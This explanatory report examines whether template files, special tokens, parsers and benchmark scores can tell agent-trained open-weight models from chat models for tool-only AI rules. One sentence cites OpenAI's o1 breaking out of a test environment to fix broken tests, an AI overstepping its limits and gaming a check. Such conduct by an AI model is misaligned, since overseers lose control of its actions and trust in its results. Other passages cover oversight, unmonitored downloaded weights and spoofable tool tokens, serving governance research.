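# Technical markers that distinguish agent-trained open-weight models from chat models

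## How an open-weight model is run as a chatbot or as an agent

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta popularised the release of such models with Llama in 2023, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and Google have since published open-weight families. Some of these are *chat models*, trained mainly to converse, which take in a message and produce an answer. Others are *agent-trained models*, which had further training on multi-step tool use. They write a request for a web search or a shell command, read the result and continue from there, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The distinction matters for regulation because some proposals for governing AI would permit systems that work as tools and restrict systems that act as agents. Anyone applying such a rule to a downloadable model would have to find out which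 kind it is.

### What a release contains

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of small computing units joined by connections. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a *weight* as the strength of a connection. Training adjusts these billions or trillions of numbers until the network predicts text well. The weights hold much of what the model has learned (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). A person who downloads an open-weight model gets a copy of its weights, unlike someone who uses GPT or Claude through an app.

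Several other files come with the weights. Kimi K2-Instruct-0905, a one-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, is fairly typical. Its weights fill 62 files. A 126-line configuration file gives the network's dimensions, which software needs to assemble the weights into a working model. The *tokenizer* converts text into tokens, which are integers that each stand for a word or part of a word, and converts tokens back into text. Kimi K2's vocabulary has about 160,000 entries, including *special tokens* that mark structure, such as the start of a user's turn. The *chat template* is 52 lines of code that turn a list of messages and any tool definitions into a single string for the model. The *model card* is the developer's description of the model, with benchmark scores and sample code. For the later Kimi K2.6, Moonshot AI also included eight small files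 of benchmark results, three of them from tests of software work.

Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training code, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open source". Training changes the weights but leaves no readable record in them, so outsiders have to use the other files, the developer's account, or the model's behaviour to infer whether training included tool use.

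Once a model's weights are released, nobody can recall them. A hosting site can delete its copy, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual misusers, but it does not affect copies that people have stored at home or uploaded elsewhere. Other accounts on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, already hold full duplicates of both Kimi K2 releases. Licences can permit this copying. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026), for example, grants its permissions free of charge to any person who obtains the weights, configuration files, code or documentation. Corrections are also hard to spread because, as Tse and colleagues note, an update works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem partly because their risks spread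 irreversibly. Classification therefore has to take the models already in circulation as they are, since a labelling scheme that relies on developers' cooperation can help only with future releases.

### One question, asked twice

Consider a user who asks for the current temperature in Paris, an example from Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide for programmers.

When the model runs as a chatbot, the program around it keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each with text and a role (system for standing instructions, user, or assistant). The chat template joins the list into one string, marks where each message begins and ends, and adds the marker that opens an assistant's reply. The tokenizer turns the string into integers, and the network uses them to compute a probability for every entry in its vocabulary as the next token. The software picks one, appends it and runs the network again,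 and repeats this until it picks the token that ends a message. The tokenizer then converts the new tokens into text for the user.

That answer cannot contain a measurement, because no step consulted a weather service. The model may output a typical figure for the season, an invented figure, or a statement that it has no current data.

A chatbot conversation is largely a matter of formatting. According to Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates*, these models all "continue a sequence of tokens", whether or not their developers trained them for chat. If the programmer leaves out the marker that opens the reply, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

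Suppose the programmer supplies a function called get_current_temperature, which takes a location and a unit. The template writes the function's name, arguments and description into the prompt, and the model generates text as before. In the guide, the model is Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter relative of Llama 3. The text it generates is a *tool call*, a small structured record containing the function's name, "Paris, France" and "celsius".

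At this point nothing has happened outside the model, which, in the words of Hugging Face, "cannot actually call the tool itself". The surrounding program has to find the record in the text, run the function with those arguments and append the result to the message list under a new role, "tool". It then applies the template to the longer list and calls the model a second time. The prompt now contains the number 22, and the model produces a sentence giving the temperature in Paris as 22°C. (The guide's function is a dummy that returns 22 for any city. Nothing in the prompt would reveal that to the model.)

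The surrounding program is the *harness*, which many engineers call a scaffold. Some writers use "scaffold" for what a programmer assembles before a run and "harness" for the software that carries out the run, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds that the two phases blur in practice, and "harness" can cover both.

Agents repeat this cycle many times. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness queries the model, runs any tool call it returns, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model replies without a tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each pass lengthens the prompt, which could eventually exceed the *context window*, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once. Codex therefore replaces the history with a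 shorter version once it passes a threshold. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes much the same loop in six phases, one of which checks for this overflow. The pattern is common enough that Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defined an agent in one line as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

The harness does all of the looping. Kimi K2's model card shows this with two short Python functions that call the same model. One sends a list of messages and displays the reply. The other, about thirty lines long, also sends a list of tools and repeats the request as long as the replies contain tool calls. In both, the same weights predict the next token of a string. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single question and answer as a degenerate case of an agent run, with one model call and no external action.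 The harness can also change how an agent behaves while the model stays fixed. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update may alter which tools are available, how the history is managed or when the loop ends.

The weights still matter, because a loop achieves something only if the model predicts a well-formed and sensible call at each step, and models differ greatly in how well they do this. vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the manual for a program that serves open-weight models, warns that the smaller Llama models frequently fail to produce calls in the correct format. Serving software can force the format by restricting which tokens the model may produce. According to the manual, this guarantees a call that a program can parse, but not a high-quality one, so the quality still depends on the model's training.

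### The stages of training

Developers usually describe training as four stages. *Pre-training* adjusts the weights to predict the next token across a large, varied body of text. *Mid-training* continues that prediction on a smaller, more specialised mixture, often rich in code, mathematics or text written as instructions. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate example responses, which may be complete records of an agent carrying out a task. *Reinforcement learning* has the model generate its own outputs and adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely.

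The first three have nearly the same mathematical objective. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the quantity that pre-training maximises as the average, over texts in the training data, of

Σ log P(x_t | x_<t),

where x_t is the token at position t and x_<t is everything before it. Supervised fine-tuning maximises

Σ log P(y_t | x, y_<t),

where x is now an instruction and y the desired response, so that only the tokens of the response count towards the score. Neither formula treats a tool call differently from a line of verse. If the desired responses contain tool calls, the model learns to predict tool calls.

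Mid-training is the newest and least settled of the four names. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it loosely for any phase between pre-training and fine-tuning, typically with less data than the former and more than the latter. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models now include such a stage. The paper's own recipe, developed at NVIDIA, trains on hundreds of billions of tokens, mostly from software repositories, proposed code changes and build logs, with a small share of agent records. A model can therefore be trained on agent data well before fine-tuning begins.

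The order of training stages also varies. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open models, distinct from Kimi K2. Three had supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, two had fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, and the smallest had no fine-tuning. Knowing that a model went through a given stage therefore does not reveal much about whether it learned to use tools. The content of the stage matters more, but outsiders usually cannot inspect it.

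### Markers and their errors

A *marker* is an observable feature of a release that someone uses as evidence that the model is agent-trained, or at least able to work as an agent. A simple candidate is a chat template file with a slot for tool calls. This marker can produce both *false positives*, which are models that have the marker but lack the property it is meant to indicate, and *false negatives*, which are models that have the property but lack the marker.

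The false positive comes from a matched pair of small models, VectrayX-600M and VectrayX-1B. They share a tokenizer, including the special token that opens a tool call, and the same template code formatted the training data of both. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) reports that one of them emits the token reliably, while the other gives it a probability of between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred thousand as the first token of a reply. An inspector who read only the template would pass both as able to call tools. (Since the training data of both contained the token, an inspector who asked about training instead of ability might score the case differently.)

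Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, describes the model as an "agentic model" designed for long coding tasks, among other things. But Moonshot AI released it without the usual template file and put the formatting rules in a Python program instead. A script that searched for the standard file would find nothing and could produce a false negative, listing one of the most capable open-weight agents as a chat model. A broader marker that also accepted formatting rules written in Python would catch Kimi K3, but it would not solve the problem with the VectrayX pair.

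A good marker must first be accurate. It must wrongly flag only a small share of the models without the property and miss only a small share of the models with it. This must hold for the models people download, including unusual ones.

A marker should also be easy to check from the released files. A script can look for a template in seconds, but running Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, takes a server full of data-centre chips. Benchmark scores fall in between, because anyone can read the figure on a model card, but confirming it requires running the model on the whole test in a suitable harness.

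The remaining requirement is that a marker resist later edits, and template files are easy to edit. Outsiders uploaded a substitute template for Kimi K3 within hours of its release. It had errors, but another contributor then wrote one whose output exactly matched that of the official formatting program in all 24,000 randomised test conversations. vLLM lets an operator replace the template with a single start-up option, and deleting a template is even easier. The template in a downloaded copy may therefore reflect whoever last edited the copy. Weights take more effort to change, but people routinely fine-tune them.

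These requirements conflict. The features that are easiest to check are mostly short text files, which are also the easiest to alter. Nobody can change a model's past training, but the files contain no dependable record of it. Anyone writing a rule that restricts AI to tools would have to determine whether any marker, or combination of markers, meets all three requirements well enough to sort the open-weight models released from 2023 to 2026 into tools and agents.

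## What "agentic" could mean: training, capability or use

Counting a marker's errors requires first deciding what the marker should detect. "Agentic" may describe a model's training, meaning the developer trained it on multi-step tool use. It may describe capability, meaning the model can finish multi-step tasks in a good harness. Or it may describe use, meaning an operator is running the model in a loop with tools. The three often coincide, but not always. Both VectrayX models had the tool-call token in their training data, but only one produces it reliably.

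### What the tool/agent distinction was for

The distinction between tools and agents predates chatbots built on large language models. Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting it. Karnofsky gives Google Maps as an example of a tool. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one for the driver to accept or reject. Tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. A tool then reports that action to the user, with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the calculation from the action, and Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception from a program that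 nobody had instructed to maximise anything.

On Karnofsky's account, the same software can be a tool or an agent. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also list its candidate answers with their scores. Language models fit this part of the account well, because a tool call is only text until a harness runs it, and the operator can have the harness show each call to a person first. The weights alone would therefore be neither tool nor agent. Language models fit less well with Karnofsky's requirement that a tool let the user inspect how it ranked the options, because any ranking a model gives is also generated text.

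In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argued that tool AIs would become agents. A person who approves every action slows the system down. If approval takes a share h of the time per decision, speeding up everything else can make the system at most 1/h times as fast, so an overseer who accounts for half the delay in a trading program limits it to twice its present speed. The disadvantage of keeping the overseer grows as the AI improves. Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to gather and how long to compute should reach better conclusions than one that cannot. An agent can do a tool's job too, by taking no action except communicating, provided it has learned when acting does not help. These arguments about incentives do not show that a tool-only rule is unworkable, but they suggest that developers will keep adding agent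 training to general-purpose models, which would leave fewer plain chat models for such a rule to exempt.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expected agents to matter less. In Drexler's model, *comprehensive AI services*, advanced AI is a growing collection of services, and agents are one class of product among many. Translation is the standard example, because it turns one text into another and doesn't require plans about the wider world. Drexler also distinguishes how a system is developed from what the finished system does. Developers can use reinforcement learning to build a product that performs one bounded task and learns nothing further. If that is right, training with reinforcement learning is weak evidence of agency unless one also knows which tasks the training covered.

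Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* is one of two proposals from 2025 that based a programme on the distinction. The essay was first posted in 2023 and is best known in its final revision of March 2025. It defines tool AI by its autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre considers systems strong in one of these properties the least problematic, says that those strong in two need major efforts to manage, and argues that nobody should build systems strong in all three. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he adds that people must make the key decisions and that any autonomy must come with a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. It is hard to see how a developer could give such a probability for weights that strangers will run in their own harnesses. Aguirre calls for strong restrictions on public release, arguing that users can probably remove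 any built-in safeguards.

The other proposal, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), is a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate the probability of answers to questions without pursuing any outcome. Bengio and colleagues divide agency into *affordances* (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. They claim that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control of it. Scientist AI would have no goals and very few affordances.

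Bengio and colleagues hold that a model trained only to predict human text is not goal-directed, but that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback typically make it so. This puts the boundary between raw pre-trained models and chat models, so it does little to separate chat models from agent-trained ones. On this view, an ordinary chatbot already has goals and some intelligence, and differs from a coding agent largely in its affordances, which the harness supplies. Bengio and colleagues also accept that a user could turn even Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results, as a harness does. As remedies, they propose laws and a second copy of the system that blocks dangerous answers. The second copy would offer little protection once people could download the weights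 and run them without it.

### Agency by degrees

Other researchers treat agency as a matter of degree. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination. *Underspecification* is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without being told how. *Directness of impact* is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which it acts as if designed or trained for a particular measurable objective. *Long-term planning* concerns decisions that depend on one another over time. For example, someone using a search engine for a literature review has to type queries, read papers and compile the results, while a more agentic system needs only the topic.

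*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and proposes levels for each. Autonomy runs from A.0, where a system can act only as the person in charge dictates, to A.5, where it performs every task without oversight. Efficacy depends on both how much a system can change its environment and what kind of environment it is. A system that can take only a narrow set of actions in the physical world and a system with wider powers that can act only through human intermediaries are both rated E.3.

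A tester can measure some of these eight dimensions by running the weights, but others depend on the operator. Nobody can read any of the eight directly from the numbers in a weight file.

| Dimension | Can a tester measure it by running the weights? |
|---|---|
| Underspecification | Yes, by setting goals without giving a method |
| Long-term planning | Mostly, though the definition also covers the designer's purpose |
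| Goal-directedness | Partly, since the prompt may supply the goal |
| Directness of impact | No, it depends on whether a person checks the output |
| Autonomy | Only its upper limit, since the operator sets the oversight |
| Efficacy | No, it depends on the tools and the environment |
| Goal complexity | Yes, for a given harness, by the length of the tasks the model completes |
| Generality | Yes, by testing many kinds of task |

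Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the profile of one underlying model "may vary hugely" with its environment and scaffold. Nearly all the dimensions that stay the same when the operator changes are forms of capability. A regulator who wanted a single score would still have to choose and weight the dimensions, and there is no agreed list in the literature. For example, *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), which draws its attributes from 21 scholarly works, includes the ability to coordinate with other agents, but neither of the graded accounts has a dimension for that.

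### Where the three targets disagree

An operator can use a *base model*, which is a model before any chat or instruction tuning, as an agent by running it inside a capable harness. Bengio and colleagues describe a harness that writes the agent's goals into the prompt at each turn, so that the model continues with what a person who had those goals would presumably have written. Whether the model is a capable agent depends on how often it writes sensible calls, which has to be tested. It may also have had some agent training, because mid-training can include agent records, as it does in NVIDIA's recipe, and a developer may still call the result a base model.

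Moonshot AI built Kimi K3 for long agent tasks, and the model can do them. Suppose a company runs it only as a chatbot, with no tools. A rule about use would not restrict the company, but a rule about capability would, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn against unduly burdening systems with little impact. However, anyone else with a copy of the model can make it an agent by writing a thirty-line loop.

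Trinity-Large-Preview looks at first like a chat model that users turned into an agent. The American company Arcee AI released the model, which has about 400 billion parameters, at the end of January 2026. Lucas Atkins of Arcee AI called it "a light instruct post-train" in the announcement of its successor, *Trinity-Large-Thinking* (Atkins, 2026). Arcee AI's model card, *Trinity-Large-Preview*, describes it as "chat-ready" and gives scores for knowledge, science and mathematics but none for agent work. Users still used it for agent work on a large scale. According to Atkins, the model-hosting marketplace OpenRouter served 3.37 trillion tokens of it in two months, and it became the most-used American open model in OpenRouter's collection for OpenClaw, an agent program. Arcee AI released the successor on 1 April and, in the model card *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, credits it with "agentic post-training".

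*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Singh, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) also describes Preview's post-training as "relatively light", because most of the team's time on the computing cluster had gone to pre-training. But a large share of the coding data came from agent runs. The team had models carry out multi-step programming tasks in OpenCode, a coding harness, and recorded the edits, tool calls and test results, so that Preview would learn to edit, run and test in a loop. A short stage of reinforcement learning followed, though the report does not establish that it involved multi-step tool use. OpenRouter's listing, *Trinity Large Preview*, recommends the model for storytelling and role-play, and also describes it as built to work in OpenCode and two similar harnesses.

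Preview is therefore an agent-trained model, at least by imitation, and "light" referred to the amount of post-training. The model card lists 20 billion tokens of post-training, about 0.12% of the 17 trillion used in pre-training. It does not mention the agent runs, so a reader who relied on it would have classified Preview as a chat model.

Preview's popularity is weaker evidence of its capability than it seems, partly because people could use it for free. Kilo, which makes one of those harnesses, offered it free to all its users before finishing its own coding tests, and OpenRouter also listed a free version. Atkins also wrote that the successor was far better at using tools over many turns and at staying coherent through long runs. Preview evidently worked well enough for many people to keep using it for free, which is some evidence of capability, but neither the model card nor the technical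 report includes an agent score to measure it. OpenRouter has had no provider for Preview since 30 May 2026, so its use has changed even though the weights, which Hugging Face still hosts, have not.

### From the files to the rule

These cases support an argument that released files are the wrong evidence for a tool-only rule.

1. The purpose of such a rule is to stop AI systems from pursuing goals through their own actions with little supervision.
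2. Anyone who downloads a model can add a harness, so the way people use it at release does not limit how they use it later.
3. A rule that classifies models at release must therefore concern what the weights can do in a good harness.
4. The released files mostly contain evidence about training.
5. Training and capability can differ, in either direction.
6. The files alone therefore cannot show whether the rule covers a model.

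One objection to the third premise is that rules could apply to operators instead of models. This would work reasonably well for a hosting service, which knows what it serves and can drop a model, but much less well for a private copy on someone's own machines. The premise also needs to be more precise. Any judgment of capability would have to specify the harness and the date, because what counts as "a good harness" changes as engineers improve harnesses, and later fine-tuning can add capability that a model lacked at release.

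The more serious reply accepts the fifth premise but denies that it matters much. Laws often rely on proxies, and agent training is a sensible one because it works well enough that developers pay for it. Arcee AI spent two months improving its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and Atkins attributes the successor's better tool use to that work. The proxy is probably less reliable for models without agent training. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent anyway. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix broken tests. OpenAI has not published o1's training data, so the episode cannot show that such behaviour arises without agent training, but it is a reason not to treat the absence of agent training as proof that a model is just a tool.

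Some invented numbers show what the reply requires. Suppose that 90% of agent-trained models are capable agents, against 30% of the others. Suppose also that 80% of the models with some marker are agent-trained, against 40% of those without it, and that the marker carries no further information about capability. The share of capable agents among models with the marker is then

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78,

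and among models without it

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54.

Knowing the training would separate the two groups by 60 percentage points, but the marker alone separates them by only 24 (60% of 40) because the errors at the two steps compound. So the files could sort models badly even if training predicts capability quite well.

The reply therefore depends on the quality of the evidence about training, which for Preview was in the technical report but not the model card. An inspector with the resources to run the weights can test capability directly, and would need the files mainly to decide which models to test first.

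## Tool-call templates and special tokens

The chat template is probably the first place to look for signs of agent training. Most developers write it in Jinja, a templating language, so a script can search it for the word "tools" without loading the model's weights.

### One weather query in two formats

In the earlier example about the temperature in Paris, the programmer describes the function get_current_temperature in JSON, a common notation for structured data. The same description usually works for any model, because the template converts it into the layout that the model's developer used in training.

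Alibaba's Qwen3 models use tagged JSON, in the style of the earlier Hermes models from the developer Nous Research. DeepSeek-V4, a 2026 family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses markup that resembles XML, a notation in which named tags enclose each piece of data. Following the encoding guide that DeepSeek published with the model, the same query looks like this in the two formats:

| Step | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-V4 |
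|---|---|---|
| Definition | The JSON description, with an instruction to write each call as JSON between two tags | The JSON description, with an instruction and a sample of the markup |
| Call | An opening tag, then {"name": "get_current_temperature", "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}}, then a closing tag | An opening tag for a block of calls, a tag naming get_current_temperature, then one tagged entry per argument (location: Paris, France; unit: celsius), each flagged as a string, then closing tags |
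| Result | 22, between two tags for tool responses | 22, between two tags for tool results, inside a user message |

The formats differ most in how they handle long arguments. Inside a JSON string, every quotation mark needs a backslash and every line break must be written as a code such as `\n`. A coding agent that passes a whole file as one argument has to escape hundreds of characters correctly, and missing one can make the record unreadable. DeepSeek-V4 writes strings without escaping and keeps JSON for numbers, lists and other types. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, this reduced both escaping failures and tool-call errors. Kimi K3 also uses raw strings, but according to vLLM's documentation, if an argument contains K3's closing marker, the parser cannot distinguish it from the real end of the argument.

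A tag can be a special token, with its own entry in the vocabulary, or ordinary text that several tokens spell out. Kimi K2 has five special tokens for tool use, which mark the start and end of the calls and separate a function's name from its arguments. Kimi K3 has three general-purpose tokens that open, close and separate tags of any kind, and the words "tools" and "call" between them are ordinary text. Llama 3.2 writes its calls with no opening or closing token. A search for vocabulary entries with "tool" in their names would find Kimi K2's format but could miss the other two.

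### Why each format needs its own parser

The formats multiplied partly because nobody set a standard. OpenAI documented its own chat format, ChatML, in March 2023, and many open-weight developers adopted variants of it. Five months later, OpenAI announced that it would stop documenting changes, according to *Chat Templates*, an article in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum. The documented version didn't fully support tools, so developers added their own support.

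Hermes 2 Pro put JSON between tags, and Alibaba adopted that style for Qwen2.5. Mistral's template required every call to have an identifier exactly nine characters long. Llama 3.1 used JSON, but Llama 3.2 introduced calls written as a list of Python functions, such as `[get_weather(city='San Francisco', metric='celsius')]`. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, from 2025, use channels to separate reasoning from the final answer. Kimi K2 wrapped JSON arguments in its own special tokens, and its successor K3 switched to XML-like markup, as did DeepSeek. Formats have converged somewhat, and the Laguna models use one compatible with that of GLM, a Chinese model family.

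A *parser* does the reverse of a template. It searches the model's output for the markers of a call and extracts the function's name and arguments for the harness to run. The manual for vLLM, the serving program, lists more than twenty parsers, including several for some developers' models. Qwen2.5 works with the Hermes parser, while Qwen3-Coder needs one for XML. Even a small change can require a new parser. DeepSeek-V4 kept the grammar of its predecessor V3.2 but renamed the outermost tag from "function_calls" to "tool_calls", so vLLM gave it a separate parser that differs mainly in that name. A parser can also fail when the format matches. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one that could produce invalid calls whenever the server delivered more than one token at a time, because its developers had assumed that tokens always arrive singly.

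Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, measured how a mismatched template and parser affect a model's score. They ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on parts of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether models write correct function calls. vLLM's guidance for the Qwen2.5 family recommends the Hermes parser, and with that configuration the model scored 0.00 on a set of simple Python functions. The same weights scored 0.96 with a template and parser made for the Coder models. In a separate count of 200 requests, replacing only the template or only the parser recovered no calls, while replacing both recovered 196. The model had been writing calls all along, but not in the form the Hermes parser accepts. When Wang and Sang applied a more tolerant program to 100 of the original responses, 92 passed the official check.

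The mismatch hid more apparent tool calls in larger models. The server with the Hermes parser reported no calls for any of five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, but the number of outputs per 100 that looked like calls rose from 0 at 1.5 billion parameters to 80 at 32 billion.

The parser also affects training. In a 150-step reinforcement learning run on the 7B model, changing only the parser raised executed tool calls from 10 to 16,844. A developer could therefore believe that a model had trained with tools when almost none of its calls had run. Fixing the parser did not measurably improve the model's success on held-out problems, though this was a single short run.

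### The census of 400 popular models

A census from September 2026 gives some idea of how common special tokens are. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) went through the text-generation models on Hugging Face in order of downloads and kept the first 400 whose tokenizers loaded without custom code and came with a chat template.

Zhan and colleagues examined which markers for tool calls, tool results or reasoning an outsider could insert by typing them into a message, a narrower question than whether a model can use tools. Developers can add tokens to a model's vocabulary and declare each one special or not. Hugging Face's software has an option that splits special tokens into ordinary text so that outside text can't imitate the model's structural markers, but it ignores added tokens that the developer did not declare special. The researchers encoded every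 added token with the option on and off, and recorded which ones it left intact. Among the tokens that mark tool calls, tool results or reasoning, they counted only those an outsider could insert by typing.

Of the 400 models, 255 (64%) had at least one such token. Many models share a tokenizer configuration, so these 255 accounted for 33 of the 67 distinct configurations. Each of the 255 had between 1 and 19 of the tokens, with a median of 4.

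The 64% could overstate or understate the share of popular models that can use tools. The class includes reasoning markers, such as two of Qwen3's six tokens, so a model that reasons but never calls a tool would still count. An undercount is also possible, because Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 and gpt-oss all scored zero, although vLLM has tool parsers for Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss. Models without a template were excluded from the sample. The census does show that markup for tools or reasoning is common among popular models, so a rule that treated any such token as a sign of an agent would classify most of the 400 models as agents.

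### Tool templates on models that use tools badly

Some models carry tool markup because someone copied it. Alibaba published Qwen3-8B-Base, the base model behind Qwen3-8B, with the chat model's template unchanged. Zhan and colleagues found that base models do not produce the token that ends a turn, so they keep generating until they reach the length limit. A script that compared the templates of the two Qwen models would see no difference between them. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B-Base has no template, but it declares the same 128 added tokens as the instruction-tuned version, so a search of the vocabulary would misclassify it even though a search for a template would not. (The copied files are no evidence of whether either base model saw agent data.)

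Later changes to the weights can also leave the template out of date. The vLLM manual lists Nous Research's Hermes 2 Theta among the models that work with the Hermes parser, but warns that its tool calls are of lower quality because it was made with a merge, which combines the weights of several models. Merging is common among the derivatives on Hugging Face, and people who merge models don't have to test tool use afterwards.

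Very small models provide the largest group of doubtful cases. The manual's warning about the smaller Llama models applies to the versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and it lists a tool template for both. Wang and Sang tested the general-purpose Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 100 programming problems, with a tool that ran the model's code against tests. All five sizes used the same template and parser:

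| Parameters | Problems with a parsed tool call, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1 |
| 3 billion | 11 |
| 7 billion | 63 |
| 14 billion | 77 |
| 32 billion | 88 |

The prompt made tool calls optional, so some of the smaller models' low counts may come from answering directly. All the models used the same template, so nobody could have predicted this variation from it. Size is also an unreliable predictor, since Qwen3-0.6B, which is less than half the size of the smallest model in the table, made a parsed call on 86 of the problems.

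A well-formed tool call can still name the wrong function. On the same problems, Llama 3.1 8B with the official template called the function it was supposed to write, instead of the tool for running tests, 22 times out of 100. When Wang and Sang had the server rule out calls that did not match the tool's definition, the wrong calls disappeared and the number of solved problems rose from 44 to 61. Some apparent skill at using tools can therefore come from the serving software.

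Google built FunctionGemma, a model with only 270 million parameters, specifically to call functions on devices such as phones and laptops, and expected developers to fine-tune it for their own functions. Its tool template accurately reflects that purpose. But a model that turns a spoken request into a call to set an alarm is close to what most people would mean by a tool, and a regulator who used the template to find agents would still count it as one.

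### Strong agents without a tool template

Like Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4 is a strong agent released without a Jinja template, so a scan for template files would miss both models. DeepSeek's model card for V4-Pro instead refers users to a folder of Python scripts that convert messages into the model's format and parse its replies. The card also reports that V4-Pro solved 80.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 80.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

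Moonshot AI included a template with Kimi K2 but not with K3, so the omission reflects a change in packaging. vLLM's developers had to write a dedicated component to call K3's Python code. The faulty substitute template that appeared within hours came from Unsloth, which republishes models for people to run on their own machines. A contributor on Unsloth's page compared the template's output with that of Moonshot AI's code on 1,176 conversations that included tools, and none of the outputs matched exactly.

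Some of the differences were only in spacing and order, but one could have misled the model. In the contributor's example, the model calls a weather tool for Zurich and a clock tool, and the clock tool returns its result, 14:00, first. Moonshot AI's code puts the results back in the order of the calls, but the substitute template labelled 14:00 as the weather tool's result. Anyone testing K3 with this template might have blamed the model for the template's error.

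A more general reason for false negatives is that a model can call tools without any tool template. Under the older ReAct method, the prompt asks the model to write its thought, chosen action and action input as labelled plain text, and the harness looks for the labels. Wang and Sang tried this with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The harness found a usable action on 95 of the 100 problems, compared with 84 when the model used the matching template and parser. Plain text clearly worked, though one test this small does not show that it is better. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)* also explains how operators can supply their own template when a model supports tool calling but its default template does not.

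### How much ability depends on the format

The best-documented case of a formatting fault hiding an agent's ability involves Kimi K2. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes running K2 on about 4,000 requests that Moonshot AI uses to check other companies' servers. The model made 218 successful tool calls on vLLM, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot AI's own service.

The engineer found three causes:

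1. vLLM passes a setting to the template code only if that code names the setting explicitly. K2's code did not name the one that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's reply. The prompt therefore stopped after the user's message, and the model continued the text instead of replying. This caused most of the failures.
2. When an earlier message in the conversation was empty, vLLM converted it into a list. The template expected plain text and copied the programming notation for that list into the prompt.
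3. The parser accepted only function identifiers in K2's official form. If the model wrote "search:2" instead of "functions.search:2", the parser discarded the whole call.

After Moonshot AI corrected K2's template, the number of successful tool calls rose to about 1,000 with the same weights. Someone who tested K2 before the correction could easily have concluded that it was a chat model that was poor at using tools.

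The corrected setup still produced more than 300 invalid calls, whereas Moonshot AI's service produced none. Many of the invalid calls were for tools that the current request did not offer. Moonshot AI's service prevents such calls by restricting which tokens the model can generate, so its result is partly due to the server, which does not come with the downloaded weights.

Faults of this kind seem to be common, although the evidence comes from small projects. *Contract tests for tool-calling chat templates* (toolcall-lint, 2026) covers 20 model repositories and records nine failures of required checks. The contributor who proposed a template on Moonshot AI's page for Kimi K3 maintains a similar test suite, which found only 14 of 786 templates free of both errors and warnings. Many warnings are probably harmless, but a model's published template may not be the one that works best.

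Developers can reduce a model's dependence on one format by varying the format in training. During mid-training, *K2-Horizon* mixed all nine pairings of three formats for tool definitions (JSON, XML and Markdown) with three formats for calls (JSON, XML and XML with data types). XML and Markdown each made up 40% of the definitions, and XML made up half of the calls. The aim was for the model to learn what tools are for and when to choose them instead of memorising one syntax. For some of the training data, *K2-Horizon* also randomised how the harness described tools, returned results and accepted the final answer.

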